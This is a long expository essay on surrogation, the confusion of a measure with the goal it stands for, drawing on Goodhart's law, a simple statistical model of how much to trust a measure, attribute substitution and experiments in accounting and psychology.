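# Why people mistake a measure for the thing it measures

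## What it means to mistake a measure for a goal, and how experiments detect it

Surrogation is the tendency to treat a measure as though it were the thing it stands for. The name comes from management accounting, which deals with the figures an organization collects to run itself, and most experiments on surrogation put participants in the position of a manager. It also happens outside management. Someone who takes up walking to get healthier, and counts steps to keep track, may end up caring about the count. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on whether the person who surrogates believes something false or has come to want something different. A related question arises for computer systems that engineers train to raise a score.

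A construct is something a person cares about but cannot observe directly, such as customer satisfaction or the success of a strategy. A measure is an observable quantity that stands for it. For example, a firm that wants satisfied customers might survey them and average their answers. The average moves with satisfaction, but it also moves with the wording of the questions and with how many unhappy customers reply. A manager who surrogates stops distinguishing the measure from the construct. When the score goes from 8 to 9, this manager concludes that satisfaction has risen by the same amount and sees no need to investigate further.

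Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, gave the phenomenon its present name. They defined it as managers failing to fully appreciate that a measure only represents a construct, and behaving as if the two were the same. The survey score example comes from their next paper, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), which adds that the confusion harms a manager's decisions only to the extent that the score captures satisfaction imperfectly. Later authors have kept the definition but applied it more broadly. For example, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, a brain-imaging study, applies it to individuals in general.

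The definition is hard to test because an experimenter can see only one half of it, the behavior, and has to infer from that the other half, the failure to appreciate that the measure is not the goal.

The term "surrogate" is older than the psychological research. The accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri was interested in what it means for a figure in the books to represent anything, and he opened *The foundations of accounting measurement* (1967) with a chapter on representation, language and measurement. He called the thing represented the "principal" and whatever represents it the "surrogate", so a stock of goods in a warehouse is a principal and the inventory figure is its surrogate. (Economists use "principal" differently, for a person who hires an agent.) Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, quotes Ijiri's 1975 statement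 that measurement figures have "no utility in themselves" beyond representing the state of other things.

Every accounting figure is a surrogate in Ijiri's sense, which does not imply a mistake. Medical statisticians still use the word in this neutral way, for an early marker that stands in for an outcome that takes years to observe. In 2012, Choi and colleagues turned the noun into a name for the error of forgetting that a surrogate is only a stand-in.

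Accounting researchers had already been studying a related error called functional fixation. Korzeniowska, in *Theoretical Framework of Research on Functional Fixation in Accounting*, traces the idea to psychology, where it describes people's difficulty in seeing that a familiar object could serve an unfamiliar purpose. In the 1960s, accounting researchers adapted it to people who read financial figures. Typically, a reader keeps interpreting a profit figure in the old way after the firm has changed the method that produces it. This kind of fixation appears when there is a change in how the figure relates to what it measures, whereas surrogation can occur without one because that relationship can be imperfect from the start.

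### Reliance, gaming and surrogation

Strategic Finance, a magazine for management accountants, describes an IT help desk whose managers want technical problems solved quickly and reliably, and measure each technician by the number of tickets closed per shift. So technicians pick the easy tickets, and the hard ones sit in the queue, sometimes for weeks.

People can attend to that number in three different states of mind. A supervisor who sees that one technician's count has halved, and goes to find out why, is using the measure sensibly. A technician who knows that the hard tickets matter more, but closes easy ones because the bonus depends on the count, is gaming. A technician who closes easy tickets in the sincere belief that a high count is good service is surrogating. An observer could not tell the gaming technician from the surrogating one by watching them, because both close the same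 tickets in the same order.

Their shared conduct can be called operational distortion, which means changing how the work is done to raise the measure without a matching gain in the construct, whatever the person believes. The magazine Strategic Finance uses "gaming" and "operational distortion" more or less interchangeably, but here gaming requires that the person know the construct does not improve. It also distinguishes operational distortion from reporting distortion, in which the technician falsifies the data, for instance by recording tickets that never existed.

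Paying attention to a measure is often reasonable. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) gives some standard examples. Advertisers optimize for clicks because purchases are rarer, and AIDS trials track viral load and immune-cell counts because deaths may take years to accumulate. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of academic journals. Ideally, editors would know whether a finding will replicate before accepting a paper, but they have to decide before that information exists, so they use something else. Even a crude target can be useful. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on waiting-time targets in New Zealand's emergency departments, acknowledges that such targets have distorting effects but says they also brought real improvements. It distinguishes the measure from the target. Hospitals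 need to know how long patients wait in order to run the department safely, whereas the target is an outside constraint meant to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to give everyone a six-hour wait.

Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) is the classic treatment of behavior that follows rewards. In one of its examples, voters say they want candidates to explain how they would fund their promises, but withhold support from candidates who do. Candidates understand what voters reward, so they keep to lofty generalities.

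Writers on surrogation do not always distinguish it from gaming. Akinyele applies the term to university teachers who know that student evaluations will affect their own assessment, and who give higher grades near the end of the semester to improve those evaluations. This looks more like gaming, because the teachers know how the evaluation works and nothing in the example suggests that they think they are teaching better. The sales scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, which management writers cite as surrogation, raises the same doubt.

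### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measures once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down when the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." John and colleagues, in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), give the example of teachers who teach to the test until scores no longer reflect the quality of education, and note that economists, ecologists and machine-learning researchers have all described something similar.

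Goodhart's law concerns the relation between a measure and the construct it stands for, which can fail even when everyone involved understands the situation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways it fails. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for luck, so the construct falls short of what the score suggests. In the extremal kind, pressure on the measure moves the system into a region where the old relation does not hold. In the causal kind, intervening changes the relation. For example, someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind and make the model inaccurate. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen without uncertainty or a wrong idea of how the system works, although mistaken causal beliefs can also cause it.

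Their remaining kind, the "adversarial", involves other people with purposes of their own. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a simple example of people responding to a metric. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning. They can do this without believing that asking questions is the same as learning. Braganza suggests more broadly that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors, which would make all such systems subject to Goodhart's law.

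Surrogation can occur without Goodhart's law. A manager who takes a single survey result at face value has already made the mistake, even if nobody has put pressure on the survey. Manheim treats surrogation as a separate problem for this sort of reason and traces it to vague or incoherent goals, which lead managers to "forget that measures are imperfect proxies".

### A benchmark for how far to trust a measure

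To say that someone trusts a measure too much, one needs an idea of how much trust would be right. A simple statistical model supplies it. Let C be the construct and M the measure, both expressed as distances from their averages and in the same units, and let

M = C + e

where e is error: everything that moves the score without moving the construct. Assume that C and e are independent, normally distributed and centered on zero. The variance of M is then var(C) + var(e), and the covariance of C with M is var(C), because the error contributes nothing to it. For normal variables the best estimate of C, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is M multiplied by the covariance and divided by the variance of M. So the best estimate is w* × M, with

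w* = var(C) / (var(C) + var(e))

The weight w* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the construct. If satisfaction scores across a chain of shops have a variance of 4, with 3 from real differences in satisfaction and 1 from noise, then w* is 0.75. A shop that scores 2 points above the average is probably about 1.5 points better, and the other half point is likely to be luck. The weight ranges from 0 for a survey that is pure noise to 1 for a perfect one.

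Manheim and Garrabrant use the same sum to describe the regressional Goodhart effect, in which the construct is predictably smaller than a high score suggests. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat and advise, "just use Bayes!" Multiplying by w* follows that advice. A manager who does so can pick the top-scoring shop out of a hundred and still estimate its quality correctly on average.

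A person may give the measure a weight w that differs from w*. Excess weight is the difference w − w*, and it is an error of belief. Someone who literally equates the score with satisfaction has w = 1, so their excess weight is exactly the share of noise in the scores. If that share is tiny, even this complete confusion is nearly harmless. Excess weight is a matter of degree, since a person whose w is well below 1 can still give the measure more weight than w*.

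The result depends on these assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), start from the same sum and show that the normal distribution is a mild case. When extreme errors are more common, high scores can become a bad sign. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error and construct are independent. The normal version is an adequate benchmark for everyday measures under little pressure.

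### One choice, two explanations

Suppose the variances of C and e are equal, so that w* = 0.5, and a manager is choosing between two projects. Option A raises the measure by 10, and with no other evidence, the expected gain in the construct is 5. Option B raises the measure by only 2, but the manager has solid independent evidence that it raises the construct by 6, so B is the better choice.

A manager might choose A because they give the measure too much weight. This manager values A at 10w and B at 6, and so prefers A whenever w is above 0.6, which is only 0.1 more than the correct weight.

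A different manager may have correct beliefs and still choose A. This manager expects 5 from A and 6 from B but has come to like high scores for their own sake. If the manager values C + kM, where k is the worth of a point on the measure, then A is worth 5 + 10k and B is worth 6 + 2k, so the manager chooses A when k is above 0.125. This kind of worth is called acquired value, and it is a change in what the person wants.

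| Manager | Worth of A | Worth of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, cares only about the construct | 5 | 6 | B |
| Excess weight on the measure (w = 0.7) | 7 | 6 | A |
| Correct beliefs, acquired value (k = 0.2) | 7 | 6.4 | A |

A manager could therefore choose A because of either an error of belief or acquired value, and an observer cannot tell which from the choice alone. Asking the manager how much A will improve the construct might distinguish the two. A manager who gives the survey too much weight would answer 7, while one for whom the survey score has acquired value would answer 5 and still choose A. Better information about the survey's accuracy should change the first manager's answer but not the second manager's choice.

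The example is only an illustration. Its numbers are arbitrary, and it does not assume that people do such sums. Some may ignore the evidence about B and just compare 10 with 2, in which case they choose A at any positive weight.

It also assumes that A raises the score in the usual way, with construct and error contributing in their normal proportions, which may not be the case. A treatment can improve a marker and worsen the outcome even though the two are strongly associated. Statisticians call this the "surrogate paradox", and *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* treats the danger as long established. If option A consisted of coaching customers to tick higher boxes, its true gain would be zero, and someone who credited it with 5 would be mistaken even with the right w* for ordinary scores. So a person can misjudge an option without misjudging the measure in general,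 and an experimenter has to be clear about which of the two the participants had enough information to judge.

### What a valid test requires

Experiments must give participants options that the measure and the construct rank differently. If the option with the best score is also the best option, a sensible person, a gamer and a surrogator will all choose it, so the experimenter can't tell them apart by their choice.

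The experimenter must also know the right answer. People rely too heavily on a survey only if they give it more weight than it warrants, and in a real firm hardly anyone knows how much weight that is. This is the main reason the evidence comes from laboratories and invented companies, and why case histories of firms that chased a number prove so little.

Performance pay makes surrogation harder to detect. A bonus of b for each point on the measure takes the same place in a manager's calculation as k. The manager now values C + bM, and a large enough b makes A the profitable choice even for someone who is neither confused nor attached to high scores. In Akinyele's experiment, eighty online workers read a short business case and made decisions, some for a fixed payment and others for pay that depended on performance, with a total of up to $9.00 at stake. Those on performance pay surrogated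 significantly more, by the study's measure, while describing the company's culture as controlling or flexible made no difference. But gaming would produce the same gap, because people who earn more by following the measure have a reason to follow it. Akinyele's prediction itself rested partly on the argument that such workers have little incentive to look beyond the metric.

An experimenter can deal with this by removing the bonus and checking whether participants still prefer A. Choi and colleagues did this in 2012, and in a chess experiment, Jeremiah Bentley compared players' bets before, during and after a period in which a boss judged them. Alternatively, the experimenter can pay participants less for following the score. Chang, Cheng and Wang used investment decisions with opportunity costs in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023). They found that managers surrogated less when they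 were free to adapt their own performance measures, provided the business environment was changing quickly.

Paying participants for the construct can also help distinguish acquired value from excess weight. Suppose that, in the A and B example, the payment doubles what each unit of C is worth to them. The manager with acquired value now compares 10 + 10k with 12 + 2k and needs a k above 0.25 to stay with A, twice as much as before. The manager with excess weight compares 20w with 12, so the threshold is still 0.6. Higher pay should therefore lead some managers who merely like high scores to switch to B, without changing the choices of those who give the measure excess weight. In practice the contrast will be less clean, because people may think harder when more money depends on the answer, which could also reduce the mistake. An experimenter can better tell which of the two is at work by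 also asking participants what they expect each option to achieve.

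## Attribute substitution, or answering an easier question

When Choi and colleagues named surrogation, they proposed that it happens because people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Suppose a manager has to decide which of two projects will do more for customer satisfaction. That is hard to work out, but the manager has a forecast of each project's survey score. So the manager picks the project with the better score and sincerely believes that customers will like it more. This would be an error of belief, and it would lead the manager to give the measure too much weight.

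Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, described attribute substitution as part of a general theory of judgment. A person trying to judge one property, the target attribute, judges another in its place, the heuristic attribute (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gives the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Most people don't know the figure, so they may judge how easily they can think of couples who broke up quickly and report the result as a proportion.

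### How the swap happens

People substitute one attribute for another only when the one they mean to judge is hard to assess, a related one comes readily to mind, and they fail to reject the swap.

The first two requirements concern what psychologists call accessibility, the ease with which a thought comes to mind. Someone who glances at a tower of toy blocks gets an immediate impression of its height, but would have to multiply to find the area the blocks would cover if laid flat. Accessibility depends on the object, on what the person has just been thinking about, and on the person's skill. A chess master, for example, sees things on a board that a beginner does not.

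Kahneman explains why people fail to reject the swap by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and it supplies impressions. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and among other things it checks those impressions before the person acts on them, but the checking is usually lax. Frederick gave students this puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Half of 93 Princeton students got it wrong, as did 56% of 293 students at the University of Michigan, although any of them could have checked the answer in seconds.

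A strategy and its measure seem to fit this pattern well. A manager can read the measure off a screen, but judging whether a project helps "build lasting relationships with customers" means imagining how different customers will react over several years. *Surrogation* (2018) describes giving abstract objectives a more concrete form as a primary purpose of measurement, so a firm that measures its strategy deliberately makes the heuristic attribute accessible. The firm also chose the measure because it is related to the strategy, so an answer based on it will rarely look wrong enough to make anyone check.

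In *Making your numbers*, a magazine article about business metrics (Voyles, 2023), Bill Tayler, one of the three researchers who named surrogation, gives an example from parenting. He is delighted when a child comes home with straight As, but a straight-A student may be taking classes that are too easy, and a B student may be learning more. The parent wants to know how well the child is being educated, but a glance at the report card is enough only to tell what grades the child got.

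According to Kahneman, people who substitute understand the question but "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one." This makes the theory narrower than the everyday description of surrogation, in which a manager comes to believe that the score *is* satisfaction. If substitution is the cause, the manager would readily agree that a survey is an imperfect guide but still choose projects by their scores. Asking managers whether they understand the limits of a measure would therefore not detect the mistake.

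Kahneman uses judgments of distance to illustrate how people can fail to use what they know. People judge how far away a mountain is partly by how blurred it looks, so they misjudge the distance when the air is unusually clear or hazy. They know what the weather is like and could allow for it, but mostly they do not. Similarly, a manager may know that only the happiest customers returned this month's survey and still treat the average score as if it represented all customers.

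In terms of the statistical benchmark, complete substitution means giving the survey a weight of 1, however accurate it is. A manager who senses a problem and adjusts part of the way will use a weight between 1 and the correct weight, w*. The theory therefore predicts both that people will trust measures too much and that their trust will respond too little to how accurate the measure is.

### Tests of substitution outside accounting

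Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested something close to this in a study published in 1973. Participants read a sketch of a graduate student, "Tom W.", who was intelligent, orderly, uncreative and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying them. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, so resemblance and popularity were negatively correlated (−0.65, using a third group's estimates of popularity).

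The people who judged likelihood were graduate students in psychology, and the researchers told them that the sketch was based on tests of doubtful validity, taken when Tom was in high school. With evidence that poor, they should have relied on the popularity of each field. Instead, their average rankings correlated at 0.97 with the rankings of resemblance. They seem to have answered "How likely is it?" with "How similar is he?" and almost ignored the quality of the evidence.

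Kahneman and Tversky's better-known "Linda" problem gave a similar result. Linda is a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Of the people who ranked statements about her by likelihood, 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first can't be more likely than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Of those who ranked the statements by resemblance, 85% chose the same order, which is sensible when judging resemblance. The two groups' average rankings of all eight statements had a correlation of 0.99.

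These are correlations between group averages, so they show less about how any one person reached an answer than their size suggests. They also don't rule out that people understood the question differently from the experimenter. Kahneman accepts that this can happen. In a study of basketball games, people's estimates of each team's chance of winning matched their ratings of the teams' strength almost perfectly, and people could reasonably take a question about who will win as a question about who is stronger. But Kahneman thinks it very unlikely that educated people understand probability to mean simply similarity.

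Strack, Martin and Schwarz provide better evidence that accessibility causes the swap, because they manipulated it by changing the order of two questions. They asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers had almost no correlation when the happiness question came first, but a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question did. Kahneman thinks the dating question evoked a feeling about one part of life, which students then reported as their overall happiness. If so, a manager who has just looked at a dashboard should be more likely to judge the strategy by what was on it.

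### Paying for one measure or for several

Choi and colleagues expected that tying pay to a measure would increase substitution. Such a bonus draws attention to the measure, which should then come to mind more easily when the manager is supposed to be thinking about the strategy. They also expected the effect to be strongest when pay depended on a single measure. With several measures of the same strategy, no single number can replace it, and the manager has to consider how the measures fit together. In two experiments, they found both effects. Participants substituted a measure for the strategy most when a single measure determined their pay, and less when several did.

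To find out whether participants only wanted the money, Choi and colleagues removed the incentive in one case and, in another, made choosing the option with the highest score cost participants something. People still favored the measure in both cases. Someone who was only gaming the measure would have stopped, so the result is good evidence that pay doesn't fully explain their choices. It does not establish substitution, because acquired value could also keep people choosing high scores without a bonus, or even at a small loss.

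The benefit of using several measures is harder to interpret than it looks, because it could occur without any change in how people think. In the earlier choice, option A raises the measure by 10 for an expected true gain of 5, while option B raises it by only 2 but has a true gain of 6. If the firm adds three more measures of the same construct, each with an independent error of the same size, option A raises each new measure by 5 and option B raises each by 6. The average rise across all four measures is then 6.25 for A and 5 for B.

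Averaging n such measures divides the error variance by n, so the correct weight becomes

w* = var(C) / (var(C) + var(e)/n)

With four measures this rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected gain from A is still 5 (0.8 × 6.25) and B is still the better choice, but A is now much less tempting.

| What leads the manager to choose A | One measure | Average of four measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the measure (w), with no bonus | above 0.6 | above 0.96 |
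| Bonus per point (b), with correct beliefs | above 0.125 | above 0.8 |

A manager who gives the scores a weight of 0.9 would choose A with one measure and B with four, even with no better understanding of the options. With four measures, a manager who is gaming the scores would need a bonus more than six times as large to choose A as with one. So gaming, or giving the scores too much weight for any reason, could account for some of the improvement. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally, because several imperfect measures tend to disagree about an option that looks good on only one of them.

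An experimenter could separate these explanations by combining the four measures into a single index. The index would be as accurate as the four separate figures, and a bonus on it would create the same temptation. If several measures reduce surrogation because no single number is available to substitute, surrogation should return when people are given the index. If they reduce it because they are more accurate together, the index should make no difference.

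Akinyele's experiment, in which performance pay increased surrogation, is weaker support for the theory. Participants played the manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose among nine new treatment methods that would save money but might lower water quality. Those who received a bonus of 20% of the savings chose an average of 6.98 on the nine-point scale, compared with 4.56 for those on a fixed payment. But saving money is a separate goal that conflicts with clean water, not a measure of it, so participants could have chosen large savings without mistaking them for anything else. Akinyele instead explains the result by inattentional blindness, in which people who concentrate on one thing fail to see others. An inattentive participant would overlook the warning about water quality, whereas one who substitutes might read it carefully and still answer the wrong question.

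### Measures with no pay attached

If substitution depends on what comes to mind, showing someone a measure should be enough to cause it, even without pay. Black, Meservy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Surrogation fundamentals* and found that people surrogated on a measure simply because the researchers had provided it. They did so even when told that it would count the same as other measures in deciding their pay. Tayler, who worked on both this study and the 2012 one, summarized the research for Voyles by saying that incentives make surrogation worse but that it does not depend entirely on them.

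This result is important for the theory because participants followed the measure even without the most common reason for doing so. It also makes acquired value a less likely explanation, at least in the form that depends on repeated reward, since participants had never earned anything from the number. The result does not rule out another reasonable explanation, that people may take the presence of a measure as a hint about what the organization wants.

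The theory also implies that effort should help. Rejecting an easy answer relies on System 2, and Kahneman lists conditions that hinder it, including time pressure, a second task, and working at a time of day that doesn't suit the person. People who score well on intelligence tests, enjoy thinking or have had statistical training are better at rejecting easy answers. Tayler told Voyles that watching a number move takes less energy than thinking about why one wants it to move. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* gives this view some support, since it found that longer response times went with less surrogation. This is only an association, though, because people who take longer may be more conscientious or understand the business better, and either could reduce surrogation without their having to reject an easy answer.

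### Bringing the target to mind

A stronger test would change how accessible the target is and check whether the mistake becomes less common. *An indirect debiasing method* (Lee, 2019) tested probability judgments this way with business students at a North American university.

In the first experiment, 84 students could draw a jelly bean from one of two trays, and a red bean would earn them a ticket in a $50 lottery. One tray held 10 beans, including 1 red one, and the other held 100, including 9 red ones. The small tray gives a 10% chance of drawing a red bean and the large one 9%, but many people prefer the large tray because it has more red beans. In the theory's terms, they substitute the number of winning beans for the probability of winning.

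Before choosing a tray, the students searched strings of letters for vowels, which they thought was an unrelated task. For half of them, the computer flashed words such as "probability", "ratio" and "odds" for 20 milliseconds before each string, too briefly to read consciously. This technique, called priming, was meant to make the idea of probability come to mind more easily. Of the students who weren't shown these words, 45% chose the worse tray, compared with 24% of those who were.

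Lee's second experiment, with 92 students, added a group who saw words about quantity, such as "number", "many" and "more". The theory predicts that these should have little effect, because the number of red beans already comes to mind without help. The results matched. The worse tray attracted 44% of students who saw no words, 42% of those who saw words about quantity, and 16% of those who saw words about probability. (The last figure falls to 11% without the nine students who failed a simple probability question.)

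The final experiment tested a different mistake, and whether avoiding it takes mental effort. People usually give too little weight to a low starting percentage. Students read about a person who sounded like a professor but came from a group in which only 17.6% were professors, then estimated the chance that this person was one. While they worked, some had to remember a two-digit number and others a nine-digit number. Priming the idea of probability brought estimates closer to the starting percentage, but only among students remembering two digits. Those students still gave an average estimate of 51% after priming, so the improvement was partial.

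Together these results fit the theory closely. Making the target accessible reduces the mistake, but the person still needs some spare mental capacity to use it. But the evidence is not strong. The groups were small, the difference in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.039), and psychologists have failed to replicate many priming effects of this kind.

If the same process operates with measures, reminding managers of the strategy just before a decision should reduce surrogation, except when they are busy. A manager's working day is more like the nine-digit condition than the two-digit one, so posters about the company's mission may have little effect.

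Lee found that making the heuristic attribute more accessible had no effect, which is hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' explanation that pay does harm by making the measure more accessible. They can both be right if the red beans in Lee's study were already as prominent as they could be and an unpaid measure is not. But without an independent way to tell how prominent a measure is, the theory of attribute substitution can accommodate either result.

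In Choi, Hecht and Tayler's 2013 paper, managers who helped to select a strategy surrogated less, but managers who only deliberated about it did not show the same benefit. Deliberating about a strategy ought to bring it to mind at least as well as seeing a word on a screen for a fiftieth of a second. The effect of deliberating may have worn off by the time of the decision, or choosing a strategy may change something other than how easily it comes to mind, such as how much people care about it.

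### Whether people sense the swap

Kahneman says people usually don't notice that they are substituting, because they feel confident in the easy answer and have little reason to question it. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) tested this claim in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*. They reasoned that people who say the ball costs 10 cents have replaced "the bat costs $1 more than the ball" with the simpler statement "the bat costs $1". They therefore wrote a control problem that uses the simpler kind of statement, so that people can reach the correct answer of 90 cents without substituting: a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, and the magazine costs $2.

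People who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control problem. If they had been completely unaware of the substitution, they should have been equally confident in both. Something about the substituted answer bothered them, but they let it stand.

So people may notice the swap to some degree and still fail to reject it. This matters for surrogation because the difference between surrogation and gaming depends on what a person knows. A manager who picks the project with the best score and feels faintly uneasy about it knows too little to be fully gaming the measure, but is not wholly deceived either. In practice, this is more hopeful than Kahneman's version, since a manager with a doubt might respond to being asked about it.

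Researchers could run the same comparison with strategies. They would give managers some choices in which the measure and the strategy favor the same project and others in which they favor different projects, then ask how confident the managers are in each answer. If managers who follow the measure are less confident when it conflicts with the strategy, that would suggest they sensed the difference. They could also be less confident because conflicting choices are harder, which is why De Neys and colleagues made their control problem so similar to the original.

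### Explanation or new name

Attribute substitution may only restate the definition of surrogation in psychological terms, rather than explain it. The explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a measure came to mind more easily than the strategy were that people had relied on it.

Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a version of this charge against Kahneman, pointing out that some of these errors disappear when experimenters reword the problem. Kahneman replied that researchers know a good deal about what makes a thought accessible from evidence other than the errors themselves. They can also measure accessibility, because judgments of an inaccessible property are slower and suffer more when the person is doing something else. Kahneman also conceded that there is no general theory of accessibility and no prospect of one soon. Before using accessibility to explain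 surrogation, researchers should therefore time people as they judge projects by their scores and by their effect on the strategy, and show that people judge the scores more quickly.

Surrogation also differs in some ways from the cases the theory was built on. A firm tells its managers to use the survey as a guide to satisfaction, and often judges them by it, whereas nobody told the participants in the Tom W. study to use resemblance as a guide to probability. A manager who takes "improve satisfaction" to mean "improve the score" may have understood the instruction correctly, much like the people who took a question about winning a basketball game as a question about strength.

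The time scale also differs. The classic experiments concern answers that people give within seconds or minutes, whereas a firm may follow a bad metric for years, with many chances for somebody to reconsider it. The theory could explain this as the same mistake recurring with every new decision. It less easily explains a manager who has heard the objection, agreed with it and carried on as before, because Kahneman expects people who notice the discrepancy to correct their answer or abandon it.

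Even so, the theory makes predictions that the definition of surrogation does not. Suppose managers learn that a project will raise a survey score by 10 points. Half learn that the survey is very accurate, so the correct weight is 0.9, and the others learn that it is poor, so the correct weight is 0.3. The managers then estimate the true gain in satisfaction. The right answer is 9 points for the first group and 3 for the second. Some managers make the estimate while remembering a nine-digit number.

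If managers substitute the score for satisfaction, those with the long number to remember should give answers close to 10 whichever survey they have. Those free to concentrate should do better, especially after a reminder of what the survey is for. Answers near 10 would help distinguish substitution from simple distraction, because managers too distracted to take in the information about accuracy might also give similar answers for both surveys, but those could be around 6. Managers who understand the surveys and merely like high scores should give estimates near 9 and 3 when they are free to concentrate, even if they then choose the project with the best score. If remembering the long number didn't move estimates toward the score, substitution would be a poor explanation of surrogation.

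This prediction appears to be untested on measures and strategies. Choi and colleagues varied how pay depended on the measures, Black and colleagues varied whether people had a measure at all, and *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* varied whether managers could adapt their measures. Lee's experiments changed both the accessibility of the target and the load on the person, but they were about jelly beans and professors.

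## Concrete measures and abstract goals

Attribute substitution depends on the measure coming to mind more easily than the strategy. This may happen because measures are concrete and strategies are abstract. A manager can picture a customer filling in a survey, but "lasting relationships with customers" doesn't bring any particular image to mind.

Psychologists have mostly studied concreteness in single words. A concrete word, such as "table", names something people can see or touch, and an abstract word, such as "justice", names something they can't. Researchers usually measure a word's concreteness by asking many people to rate it, so concreteness is a matter of degree. They also collect ratings of imageability, or how easily a word brings a picture to mind. People generally recognize concrete words faster and more accurately than abstract ones.

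Two well-known theories try to explain why concrete words are easier to understand than abstract ones. According to the psychologist Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, people store concrete words both as words and as images, but store abstract words mainly as words. They can therefore recall a concrete word's meaning in two ways. According to the context availability theory, people understand a word by recalling situations in which it applies, which is harder to do for abstract words. If this is right, an abstract word should be almost as easy to understand as a concrete one once someone supplies a situation.

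If strategies are hard to think about because they have no image, they are always at a disadvantage to the measures that stand in for them. If they only lack a situation, a manager could make up for this by thinking of a particular customer who has stayed with the firm for ten years. *When abstract becomes concrete, naturalistic encoding of concepts in the brain* provides some evidence that the situation matters. Kewenig, Vigliocco and Skipper studied people watching movies, and found that the similarity between the brain areas active for abstract and concrete words depended on how closely a word related to the scene on the screen.

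Neither theory applies neatly to measures, because nobody can see or touch an average score of 8.2. A score is concrete only in the looser sense that it has one definite value, so findings about concepts like tables and justice may not apply to surveys and strategies.

### The brain-imaging study

Black, Kirwan, Meservy, Tayler and Williams looked for a direct link in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Management Science, 2024). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in the activity of nearby brain cells. According to Schmitt (2025), in *Why measures often hijack strategic objectives*, an article from Black's business school, the volunteers all knew something about accounting and business. In the scanner, they read concrete words, abstract words, and examples of measures and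 strategic objectives.

The researchers used the single words as a standard of comparison. Brain regions that were more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active for phrases describing measures than for phrases describing strategies, and regions that were less active for concrete words were also less active for measure phrases.

The researchers linked longer response times to less surrogation and also found that people with more brain activity surrogated less. They concluded that greater mental involvement can reduce surrogation. Black described surrogation to Schmitt as a "mental shortcut", with less brain activity when people's behavior suggests they are surrogating.

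In *Distinct brain systems for processing concrete and abstract concepts* (2005), participants identified concrete and abstract words during a brain scan. Both kinds activated a network mainly on the left side of the brain, and parts of the left temporal lobe responded equally to both. Concrete words produced more activity in several regions on both sides, including the angular gyrus, toward the back of the brain. Abstract words produced more activity in left frontal regions that earlier research had linked to speech sounds and to holding words in memory. A phrase that the brain handles "like a concrete word" would therefore differ from an abstract one in the balance of activity across a largely shared system.

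### What similar brain activity can show

Neuroscientists call it reverse inference when they observe activity in a region and conclude that a person is thinking in a particular way. How safe this is depends on what else activates the region. Let K stand for "the person is thinking of something concrete" and R for "the region is active". Then by Bayes' theorem,

P(K | R) = P(R | K) P(K) / [P(R | K) P(K) + P(R | not K) P(not K)]

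Suppose a person is equally likely to be thinking of something concrete or not, and a brain region is active in 80% of cases when people think of something concrete. If the region is also active in 40% of other cases, seeing it active raises the probability of concrete thinking from 50% to 67%. If it is active in only 10% of other cases, the probability rises to 89%. These invented figures show why activity in a region with many functions is weak evidence of concrete thinking.

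The brain-imaging study is stronger than this example because the match held in both directions. If measure phrases had only been more interesting, they might have raised activity everywhere. But a difference in difficulty could produce the same two-way pattern. The angular gyrus often becomes less active as a task gets harder, while left frontal regions often become more active. Abstract words are harder than concrete ones, and strategy phrases are probably harder than measure phrases, so the resemblance might reflect difficulty and have little to do with concreteness. Numbers are another possible cause, because the angular gyrus is also active when people recall arithmetic facts, and a phrase about a survey score may bring numbers to mind.

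If the cause were difficulty rather than abstractness, it would hardly affect the theory of attribute substitution, which requires only that the measure be easier to think about. But making strategies less abstract might then not reduce surrogation.

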